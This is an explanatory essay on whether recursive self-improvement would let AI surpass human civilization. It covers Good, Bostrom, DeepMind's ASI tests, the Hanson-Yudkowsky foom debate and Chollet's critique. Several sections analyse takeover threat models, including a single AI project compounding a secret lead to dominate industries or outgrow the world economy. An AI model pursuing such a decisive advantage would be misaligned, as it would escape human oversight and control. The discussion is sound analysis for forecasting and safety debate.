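# Whether recursive self-improvement would take AI past human civilization or only add to it

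## What it would mean for AI to be better than civilization

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. Modest forms of it already exist. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists cases in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write code for new AI systems, and ran experiments to improve them. Leading AI companies increasingly talk of giving AI more of the work of designing its successors. According to Ord, the companies both hope and fear that this could radically speed up progress.

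An AI system can be better at a task than any living person and still fall short of what people achieve together. Chess programs beat every human player, but most of what humanity can do is beyond any individual. No one person could design a modern processor, build the factory that makes it and mine the metals that go into it. That takes many thousands of specialists, using instruments and textbooks that others produced. AI systems that keep improving AI systems might surpass what people can do together, or they might remain one very good contributor to civilization. These outcomes are easy to confuse, and people have confused them since the argument that started the debate.

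### Good's argument

That argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good also called the machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it told them how to control it. As Ord points out, the argument assumes that the design step repeats, with each system creating another that is better at AI research than itself.

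The definition compares the machine with people one at a time, but the conclusion seems to be about mankind as a whole. If the machine really were the last invention that anyone needed to make, every laboratory and engineering firm would be superfluous. The argument needs a step that gets from the definition to that conclusion. Processors and AI systems come out of whole fields of research, and a machine somewhat better than the best single designer would still face thousands of designers, their tools and everything they have learned from one another. The first such machine would itself be built with all of those resources. Surpassing each of its builders individually would not show that it could build its own successor without them.

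Further premises might supply the missing step. The machine might run much faster than a person, or its owners might make a great many copies of it. Or "far" in Good's definition might mean that the machine surpasses the cleverest person by so much that the number of people no longer matters. All of these are possible, but they are additional assumptions about hardware, how well copies work together, and how much a group can do that a brilliant individual cannot. Without them, Good's reasoning supports the weaker conclusion that a civilization with ultraintelligent machines would make better machines than one without them.

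Good did think about science as a whole. In an earlier article, he imagined such machines making giant strides every month on problems in medicine and information retrieval, so that human scientists "might have to take a back seat" (Good, 1962). He wrote more cautiously here than three years later, when he used the word "unquestionably".

The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that later versions of the argument are similarly vague about which level of human intelligence a machine has to exceed before runaway growth begins. It could be the level of the smartest human who ever lived, or some quite different one. Human intelligence is one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and he saw no reason to treat it as a tipping point. Proponents reply that humans are special because they alone build artefacts that amplify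 their own intellectual abilities. But people mostly build such artefacts in groups, over generations, which suggests that a machine would have to exceed civilization.

### Bostrom's two baselines

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines two baselines. The "human baseline" is what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technical aids available in a developed country, such as a library and a computer. The "civilization baseline" is the point at which one system matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. He calls a level far above that strong superintelligence. Bostrom fixes both baselines at the levels of about 2014, so they don't rise as people and their tools improve.

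Bostrom's diagram also marks a "crossover" between the baselines. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes it as the point after which most of the inputs to the system's further growth come from the system itself. Reaching crossover is different from overtaking civilization. A small software firm may write nearly all of its own tools without matching the software industry, and an AI system might likewise do most of the work of improving itself while remaining much less capable than the rest of the world combined. Crossover could also come long after a system has passed everything humanity could do in 2014, if human researchers keep getting better and continue to do most of the work on it.

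Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing group. Bostrom illustrated it with an imaginary planet that has our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, that planet would have 700,000 of them. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better by at least the margin that separates humans from chimpanzees or dolphins.

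Civilization is itself a collective intelligence, and a strong one wherever people can split a problem into parts, work on them separately and check each solution by itself. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must be done in order, where adding people would not help. Bostrom suspects that some problems can be solved only by intelligence of higher quality, because their parts depend on one another too heavily for people to work on them separately. He asks whether an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel equal to Proust's. A single system could pass civilization on such problems without matching its size, but if there are few of them, civilization's size and organization are harder to beat.

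How much size adds to capability is disputed. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, the guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, a reader, Phil Goetz, argued that adding scientists achieves almost nothing at the margin. By his informal count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. He blamed the organization of science, which cannot absorb most of what scientists find out. Others thought it more likely that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one said that each of his graphene experiments had to be much harder than the last. Nobody in the exchange had data to settle the question. Under either explanation, humanity's combined capability is much less than the sum of its members' capabilities, so the civilization baseline is lower than a head count would suggest.

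### Two tests from Google DeepMind

Bostrom's civilization baseline is clear in concept but hard to apply, because nobody can add up the intellectual capability of eight billion people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Google DeepMind, proposes something more definite. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. A system that is superhuman in only one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, does not qualify as ASI. A single ASI may consist of millions of instances running in parallel, so the comparison can be between a collective of AI instances and a collective of humans.

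These informal terms are based on a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can compute it exactly. The argument uses it to treat intelligence as a continuum, on which AGI and ASI are regions with a wide gap between them. A system that matched human experts in every field without exceeding them would fall in that gap.

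Genewein and colleagues then describe two ways to make "exceeds large groups of experts" concrete. One, which may be called the expert-group test, compares the AI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. An ASI reliably does better than they do in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, the AI has to surpass 200,000 years of expert work within about one year. That is the effort of an entire specialized research field or a very large company.

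The other is the human-contribution test, which compares the results of an AI working alone with those of the same AI working with a large group of humans. If the results are virtually identical, humans no longer add anything. Genewein and colleagues call this "human obsolescence" and consider it a higher bar, potentially a much higher one. They use the expert-group test in their own analysis, partly because they find the word "obsolescence" misleading, since people would still be needed to use a powerful system for results that people find worthwhile, even if they could add nothing to its thinking.

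The expert-group test starts in 2010 to keep the experts from building an ASI of their own. Human performance depends on tools, and AI is a tool. If the experts could use any tools, including ones they invented during the test, they could match an ASI on any problem by first building one and giving it the problem. No system could then beat them. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years from 2010 would be too little time to build an ASI, and the field's actual history up to 2020 supports their judgment.

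The same thing happens in a milder form whenever mathematicians or engineers take up a new AI model. Their combined performance rises, which raises the standard the next model has to meet. Once a model is available to everyone, "civilization" includes it. People can always hand a problem to the model and accept its answer, so civilization with the model should do at least as well as the model alone, unless people interfere. Under this moving standard, it makes little sense to ask whether AI is ahead of civilization, but we can still ask how much of the joint result would be lost without the people.

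An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose that, of 100 unsolved problems from many fields, humans without AI solve 60, the AI alone solves 80, and humans and AI together solve 95. The AI is clearly better than humans alone, by 20 problems, but humans still add 15 that the AI does not solve by itself. Measured the same way, the AI adds 35 to what humans solve without it. In the table, this case falls between an earlier and a later one, also invented.

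| Stage | Humans alone | AI alone | Together | AI against humans alone | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 60 | 40 | 75 | 20 behind | 35 |
| Middle | 60 | 80 | 95 | 20 ahead | 15 |
| Later | 60 | 97 | 97 | 37 ahead | 0 |

If the 60 stands for what the large group of 2010 experts achieves, the middle-stage AI wins the expert-group comparison on the total count. It is less certain that this AI qualifies as ASI, because the definition covers virtually all tasks and domains. If the 15 problems it misses all came from one field, such as experimental biology, humans would still be ahead in that field. The AI fails the human-contribution test at this stage because humans add 15 problems. It passes only at the later stage, which might come many years afterward.

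The figure of 15 can also come about in different ways. Perhaps the humans solve 15 problems that are beyond the AI, or perhaps some of the 15 need both, as when a mathematician suggests an unusual way to state a question and the AI then finds the proof. The totals also leave out how long the work took. If the AI needs a week for its 80 problems and the joint team needs a year for its 95, a customer in a hurry may use the AI alone, because the humans' contribution, though real, comes too slowly to be of practical importance.

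Both tests have limits. Nobody will ever assemble 20,000 experts to work for a decade with only the computers of 2010, so evidence on that comparison has to come from problems that a whole field had already worked on before the AI arrived. The human-contribution test is easier to try, since one can give the same problems to an AI with and without human partners. But if ten volunteers add nothing, a large and well-organized group might still add something. Passing the expert-group test would also fall some way short of Bostrom's civilization baseline, because tens of thousands of experts on one problem are a small part of humanity, which works on many problems at once and has learned a lot since 2010.

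### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" does not specify how much of the work the AI does. According to METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, everyone uses the phrase to mean that models' capabilities feed back in some way into improving models, but they agree on nothing beyond that. METR says any such feedback is enough for some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk. The researcher Nathan Lambert, by METR's account, reserves the phrase for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous growth. METR itself stopped using it as a technical term, and its researchers instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

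If any feedback counts as recursive self-improvement, the process can be almost imperceptible. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is real, but it would take a very long time to have a noticeable effect. Recursive self-improvement in this sense has been under way for years, and it implies nothing about whether AI will overtake civilization.

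Accelerating feedback is a stronger condition, but it only concerns the rate of growth. People may still be doing much of the research while it holds, and the acceleration may start from a low level and end early.

Full autonomy is not enough to pass the human-contribution test, which requires an AI system to do as well without people as it would with them. A laboratory run entirely by AI could keep improving its models year after year while a rival with the same models and a hundred good researchers improved them faster. The first laboratory would satisfy Favaro and Clark's definition, as METR reports it, even though humans would still have something to contribute.

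Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" as inclusively as he can, for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. It covers a system that modifies its own files, which is self-modification in the narrow sense, and one that builds an entirely new system. Capabilities may explode, progress may speed up by some multiple, or the gains may quickly fizzle out. The advantage of this broad usage is that it doesn't decide the outcome by definition, provided that anyone who uses it states how much of the work the AI is doing.

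Self-improvement is only one way AI might reach or pass the level of civilization. Genewein and colleagues list four possible routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data for existing methods, new methods, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. They expect several could operate at once. In principle, human engineers with little help from earlier AI might build a system that outperforms every human organization. Conversely, an AI that helps a great deal with its own development might never reach that level.

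### Height, speed and predictability

In Good's intelligence explosion, machines quickly become far more intelligent than people. How far they surpass people, how fast, and whether anyone could see it coming are separate questions.

Height is the level at which improvement stops or becomes negligible. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems, though they stress that ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Their claim is compatible with very slow improvement, and a system that took eighty years to pass the civilization baseline would still have passed it.

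Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff from the human baseline to strong superintelligence: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, since more skilled effort would go into AI at that point while improving it might become easier. He conceded that no transition of that size and speed has ever happened; the Industrial Revolution took decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs his argument in ten steps and disagrees with it. It places the weakest point before the crossover, when the argument requires rapid growth although the system is not yet doing most of the work of improving itself. Even very rapid growth could stop well below civilization's level or continue past it. Ord observes that the most explosive growth models would probably stop fitting reality earlier than an exponential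 model would, though not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

Predictability depends on how the gains compare with the earlier trend. If a measure of capability has risen by ten points a year and then gains sixty in a month, that is a discontinuity, even if the level it reaches is modest. A measure that doubles every year for a decade rises about a thousandfold without any discontinuity, because its growth follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale and could have been predicted by extending that line.

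Even smooth growth can be hard to forecast, because small errors in the rate compound. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware multiplies the computing power available for AI by about 1.5, greater spending by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of roughly 10. Over ten years, that compounds to a factor of ten billion. If the true annual factor were 5, growth would be just as smooth, but the total would be just under ten million, about a thousand times less.

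## The 2008 dispute over whether one AI project could outgrow the world economy

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI project could improve itself quickly enough to outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with comments and later material. They called the disputed event "foom." By this, Yudkowsky meant that an AI would become far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours, and could then quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

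Yudkowsky observed that most critics doubted that recursive self-improvement would be fast. Hanson instead doubted that it would be local, meaning that one project would keep the gains. If every improvement soon reaches everyone, the best AI system and the rest of civilization advance together. But a project that builds on its improvements in private might overtake a civilization that still has the older tools.

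Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded program would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. This guess was cautious, since Yudkowsky called a fast, local jump likely about two weeks later.

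### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes people can use a whole set of tools to improve one another. These bursts of improvement usually run out, and by Hanson's count, no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool believes it has found another. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

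Of the people Hanson knew, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this kind of self-improvement. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including designing better computer tools. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing and email. In Hanson's view, Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team using its own tools to build better ones. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

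Hanson doubted that a glimpse of a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and those accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's case counts against the idea that a head start on a self-improving technology is enough to take over the world, though one laboratory is weak evidence for a general rule and Engelbart never tried to do so.

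### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson listed factors that make the winner's lead larger in some races than in others. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry produced much less unequal outcomes, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily by then.

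Hanson, too, thought machine intelligence might bring explosive growth. He saw history as long periods of steady growth with a few abrupt transitions between them: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about ten thousand and industry about two hundred. Farming alone raised the growth rate roughly a hundredfold. If the next transition resembled the earlier ones, Hanson expected the new economy to double every week to every month. He expected the whole economy to grow, with many participants imitating and trading with each other, though he acknowledged that farmers had displaced hunters. He also saw a 25% to 50% chance that this pattern would not continue roughly as before.

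Four transitions are a small sample to extrapolate from, and an economy can double weekly without sharing its gains evenly. Hanson's argument against a single winner therefore relied more on how people produce innovations. In a 1999 essay that he reprinted during the debate, he complained that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient units, such as space colonies, factories that make everything they need, and software that depends on nothing outside itself. For a small group to take over the world through a technological advance, progress in its area must depend only on discoveries the group can keep making by itself, and that progress must be enough to dominate all other areas. Hanson thought both conditions unlikely in a world where each laboratory depends on advances made elsewhere.

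Hanson later made the point with a parody. The land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how people there have organized themselves, and nobody understands that organization in depth. Suppose someone discovers a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a better city, people flock to it, every improvement raises the value of the next, and the designers spend their trillions on a better theory and finally on conquest. Hanson assumed that nobody fears this, because cities work well by getting many details right, and he thought minds did too. In "The Betterness Explosion", a post of June 2011, he used a similar analogy to ask whether intelligence is one thing that anyone could improve all at once. Hanania lists the post among Hanson's main pieces on AI alignment in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*.

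The analogy with cities has since become weaker. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, works for language, speech and images, so a better version of it can improve many abilities together, and cities have nothing comparable. But engineers also make many small refinements to turn a good design into a good system, as Hanson would have expected, and it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the design and how much from the refinements.

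### Yudkowsky's case for recursion

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Evolution produced brains, but those brains did not redesign evolution. Scientists build on earlier science, but with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. There are rare exceptions, such as sex, which changed how natural selection itself works. For most of history, then, a nearly fixed process had made better and better products. An AI that could understand and rewrite its own design would be both the process and the product, so Yudkowsky expected the pattern of growth to change.

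Yudkowsky compared it to a labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, so that distance rises in a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance *x* already covered, then d*x*/d*t* = *ax* for some constant *a*, and the distance grows exponentially: *x* = *x*₀e^(*at*). He thought the result for AI would be either nearly flat, if the system was too weak to improve itself usefully, or explosive, but he did not claim that it would follow this particular curve.

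The threshold comes from nuclear physics, where *k* is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes in a pile of uranium. In Enrico Fermi's experiment at Chicago in December 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. If *k* had been only slightly lower, at 0.9994, any disturbance would have died away.

In self-improvement, *k* is the size of each improvement relative to the one that made it possible. If *k* stays constant and below 1, the total gain is the initial gain multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*). Yudkowsky's example is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. If it becomes 20% faster and uses the extra speed to find more savings, then on generous assumptions the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. Here *k* is 0.2. With a *k* of 0.9, the total would approach ten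 times the initial gain, and at 1 or above it would grow without limit in this simple model. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI's self-improvement would be much less regular than a chain reaction in uranium, because the AI has to invent a new improvement each time.

He also named other sources of sudden gains. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one, as farming led to surpluses, debt records and then writing. An insight such as calculus makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. He used "magic" for methods that a smarter mind would find but we can't foresee, much as a Victorian could not have foreseen nanotechnology. The possibility of such methods is a fair reason to be less certain, but it doesn't help estimate when a jump would come or how large it would be.

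Yudkowsky's argument relied mainly on recursion, and he knew that giving a system access to its own code is not enough to produce it. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could modify its own rules for finding new rules, but it still stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight. His claim was about a system that could do AI research well and would then apply that ability to itself.

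### His answer on Engelbart

Yudkowsky used this to explain what had gone wrong at Engelbart's laboratory. A computer makes it easier to cut and paste text, but the hard part of writing happens in the author's head. If Engelbart thought that struggling with the typewriter took ten times as much of a writer's effort as it really did, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. The gain in the ability to invent better computers could be smaller still. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

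The laboratory also depended on the outside world for nearly everything. If a firm produces only 1% of the progress it uses, then making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. The other 99% still comes from outside at the old pace, and competitors get it too. A firm in this position may as well sell its tools. To pull ahead of the rest of the world, it would have to do most of the work behind its progress itself, which might be possible with an AI that could replace outside researchers and engineers.

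Hanson could partly accept this answer to UberTool, because it makes a takeover depend on self-sufficiency, which he thought futurists exaggerate. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of the outside economy an AI could absorb. Yudkowsky's illustrations relied on molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that could build almost anything, including more of themselves, from ordinary matter. A project with this technology would no longer need chip factories or power companies, but without it or something similar, an AI project still has to wait for factories. Yudkowsky also imagined emulated human researchers running ten thousand times faster than people, for whom a lead of fifty minutes would be worth about a year of work. He said that he did not believe the scenario as a whole and was using it to show how races become less stable as projects absorb their own supply chains.

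### History against mechanism

Hanson's most effective reply was to ask what historical evidence supported Yudkowsky's theory. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the great accelerations in economic growth should coincide with them. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry began when the economy became large and dense enough to support networks of specialists. He added that being able to change one's own design does not mean knowing how to improve it.

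Yudkowsky answered that growth in population or output is a poor measure of how fast knowledge improves. A better weapon may reduce the population, and a better-adapted wolf may reduce the number of wolves the land can feed. His answer is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to check. Hanson replied that someone who can't connect a theory to the historical record needs other data. Yudkowsky said he needed only rough, qualitative conclusions, but he was using them to support a claim about a timescale of weeks or hours.

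Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about extrapolation. Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, held while human engineers designed the chips. He argued that if better minds running a million times faster replaced those engineers, the old trend would no longer be a guide, because what produced it would have changed. He also took Hanson to be predicting the same growth rate whether the next big innovation was a self-improving AI or something much weaker. Yudkowsky thought that a series of drugs worth five IQ points each might cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years, and that a self-improving AI would not be limited to doubling it every month. Treating both alike seemed to him to confuse a trend with its cause. Hanson replied that he did not claim this. His figure was an estimate for the next big innovation, whatever it turned out to be, and different innovations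 might bring different rates. But that makes the figure of little use for predicting the effects of self-improving AI in particular. Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker against Hanson's claim that the gains would spread, since fast minds can copy each other too.

Hanson repeatedly asked why one AI's innovations would not soon reach the others, and why an AI would fight instead of trading. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to differ so much in design that they could share little. He added that even if AIs could share everything among themselves, a large economy of them could leave people behind, because an AI might adopt another AI's improved algorithm but a person can't install a better cortex. Hanson himself noted that chimpanzees had no way of copying the better brains that protohumans stumbled on, though among humans he gave more weight to imitation and communication.

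This may be the most important point in the exchange for the question of whether AI would move past human civilization. Even if Hanson is right that no project outgrows all the others, humans could still end up adding nothing to what the AIs achieve together.

### What a lead would have to look like

Yudkowsky distinguished three conditions for a technological race. Progress may be so smooth that no project can dominate, even if competitors share nothing. It may be steep enough that a project can pull ahead by keeping its discoveries secret, but not if it shares them. Or it may have cliffs, where one more discovery lets a project take over even if it has traded openly until then. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second case and AI to the third.

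If AI companies keep overtaking each other, or if models that anyone can download soon match the best private ones, no company is compounding a private advantage fast enough to leave the others behind. That favours Hanson's view for as long as it continues. It doesn't rule out a cliff, where a single further discovery could put one project far ahead, even of rivals with whom it had shared its progress until then. A cliff would be less likely if progress were continuous, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano later argued it would be, but one project could still pull away gradually.

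A lead measured in time also means little without knowing how fast the leader is working. If a rival is always six months behind and research moves at its ordinary pace, the leader is ahead by six months of work. If the leader's AI systems make research ten times faster, those six months contain five years of work at the old pace. The rival may be speeding up as well, and experiments and chip production may slow both down. But the gap in capability could still grow while the gap in time stays the same.

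Advances in neural networks have leaked between projects more than Yudkowsky expected. Programmers routinely adapt a network trained for one purpose to another, and hobbyists improved versions of Meta's LLaMA model by training them on text from OpenAI's GPT-4, without seeing GPT-4's internal workings. Combining networks directly is harder, because averaging the weights of two networks generally works only if they began from the same starting point and shared their early training. Learning from a model's answers also requires access to them, so a company that used its best model only internally, as UberTool planned to, would leak much less.

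### What they got wrong about how AI would be built

By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky agreed on two feasible approaches to machine intelligence. Programmers might write it by hand, or engineers might scan human brains and run them as software. Hanson thought brain emulation would probably come first, in two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-coded AI. Neither anticipated that companies would instead train large neural networks on enormous quantities of text.

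Hanson's mistake is clearest in his praise for Cyc, Lenat's project after Eurisko. Lenat had concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, so his staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand until the system could read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable and admired the size of the result. Yudkowsky called Cyc hopeless and wrote that nobody could get knowledge into a computer that way. He was right about Cyc, which did not lead to the systems that now answer questions on almost any subject and that learned from text people had written for other purposes. Even so, Hanson's broader view that content matters more than architecture has held up fairly well, as has his suggestion that a weak ability to answer encyclopedia questions might be a good place to start.

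Yudkowsky expected insight to matter much more than computing power. In his preview of the case for AI, he wrote of an "overhang" of hardware that nobody yet understood how to use. If he was right, someone who found the right ideas could go very far on existing machines. In practice, methods whose basic ideas were decades old began to work well when researchers ran them on far more powerful hardware, and building the leading models came to require an amount of computing power that few organizations can afford. This makes the basement project of his scenarios less plausible, but it doesn't refute him altogether, because the transformer was a fairly simple idea with very wide effects, and better algorithms have continued to reduce the computing power needed for a given result.

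Both men kept to their main positions after 2008. They debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. That year Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind, but he still rejected a local explosion. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that the announcement *New report* describes as a more compact successor to the debate. In it he asks what returns a mind gets from investing in its own ability, whether it can reinvest them, and whether the process then dies out or explodes. This recasts the old question about *k* as one of measurement, and *New report* claims only "some initial steps" toward an answer. About fifteen years after the original exchange, Hanania reported that Yudkowsky had come to believe that basically nothing more could be done to prevent a catastrophe.

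## Human civilization as a system that already improves itself

Hanson thought that any AI project would depend on discoveries from elsewhere in the economy. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras neural-network library, went further in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilization and only partly in brains, and that civilization has been improving itself for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. In his view, an AI with a better brain than ours would become one more part of that system. Yudkowsky quoted the essay and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

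### Intelligence and its situation

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He wrote that every intelligent system we know is specialized, as an octopus is in being an octopus and a human is in being human. He argued that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. He concluded that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by working on the brain alone, just as nobody can keep raising a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

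Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without patterns, but our world has patterns. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of another head at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two-thirds. The rule does no better than guessing if the coin is fair, but it can learn any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always sets the probability of heads at 73%. A person is more general still and would notice if heads and tails alternated. People are also more general than octopuses, since they can work on the Moon.

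As for the children, Yudkowsky thought that evolution had no reason to store in the genes what every child would find in its surroundings. It doesn't follow that a designed mind would have to learn it from its surroundings too. He agreed that any learner needs some experience of a new situation, but not that it needs a lot. For example, an AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days.

The theorem does little to support Chollet's case, since it would count equally against humans being more capable than octopuses. A more practical version of his point about situations is that some things can be learned only by trying them, which takes time and equipment. Neither man had figures for how much of AI research is like this.

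### What single brains can do

Chollet's second argument, based on exceptional people, was that our environment holds us back more than our brains do. If our brains were the limit, he reasoned, people with very high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and gain extraordinary power, but they generally don't. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of perhaps 5,000 words, never learned to read, and had little to apply their gifts to.

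Yudkowsky answered that the failure of even the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets would have been a poor reason to conclude that humans could never reach the Moon. All humans have brains of nearly the same size, speed and design, so the differences between them are little evidence of what a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster could do.

This is a good reply to the argument from IQ, but the comparison also supports Chollet's view. No human could build a rocket alone, and people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without building one. Better brains made rockets possible, but people had to accumulate knowledge and tools for a very long time before they could build them. A machine as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees might also need to accumulate knowledge and tools, although it could start from ours and might work much faster.

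In a blog post responding to Chollet, the computer scientist Boaz Barak partly agreed with him, accepting that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history. But Barak argued that humanity as a whole has made significant progress in its 200,000 years, so a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and ran faster, even without a new kind of brain.

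### From civilization to its machines

Chollet's third argument was that no individual could build an AI more intelligent than a person, though billions of people, with their books, computers and mathematics, may eventually do so. He wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves." He therefore expected that such an AI would not be able to build one greater than itself, "no more than any of us can."

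Yudkowsky pointed out that Chollet's argument requires a premise such as that no single agent can get much further than civilization does with a lot of effort. Chess programs were already a counterexample to that as a general rule. Chollet would need a reason why it holds for designing AI but not for chess, and one might be that chess programs don't have to build anything or wait for experiments. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a larger and faster mind, direct access to its own computing tools and a special talent for programming might do more than human civilization. He didn't estimate how much larger or faster its mind would have to be.

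He also cited the game of Kasparov against the World, in which the world's best chess player beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Thousands of brains together are evidently not thousands of times better than one. This makes civilization easier for a machine to surpass, as the dispute over scientists' marginal value suggested earlier. But Kasparov had learned from generations of other people's games and analysis, so his win is stronger evidence against the power of crowds than against the power of accumulated culture.

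### Evidence from tools and paper planes

Anthropologists and psychologists study how culture accumulates as people learn a technique from others, improve it and pass it on. *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture* contrasts the basic tool kit of the Tasmanians with the tool kit of state societies, which one person can no longer make or use all of.

According to one popular theory, larger populations have more and better tools. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* gives two reasons for expecting this. More people make more inventions, and a skill is less likely to die out when many people know it. The best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggested that its technology became simpler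 because the islanders then had fewer people to learn from.

The evidence that larger populations develop more complex technology is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. But better tools also feed more people, so technology may partly explain population size, and studies of hunter-gatherers have given less consistent results. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that the results of the theory's mathematical models depend on how one defines complexity, and that population size mattered much less under a definition from the economist Herbert Simon. Critics have also disputed the Tasmanian record, since the islanders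 lost simple bone tools but continued to make more complex things such as canoes.

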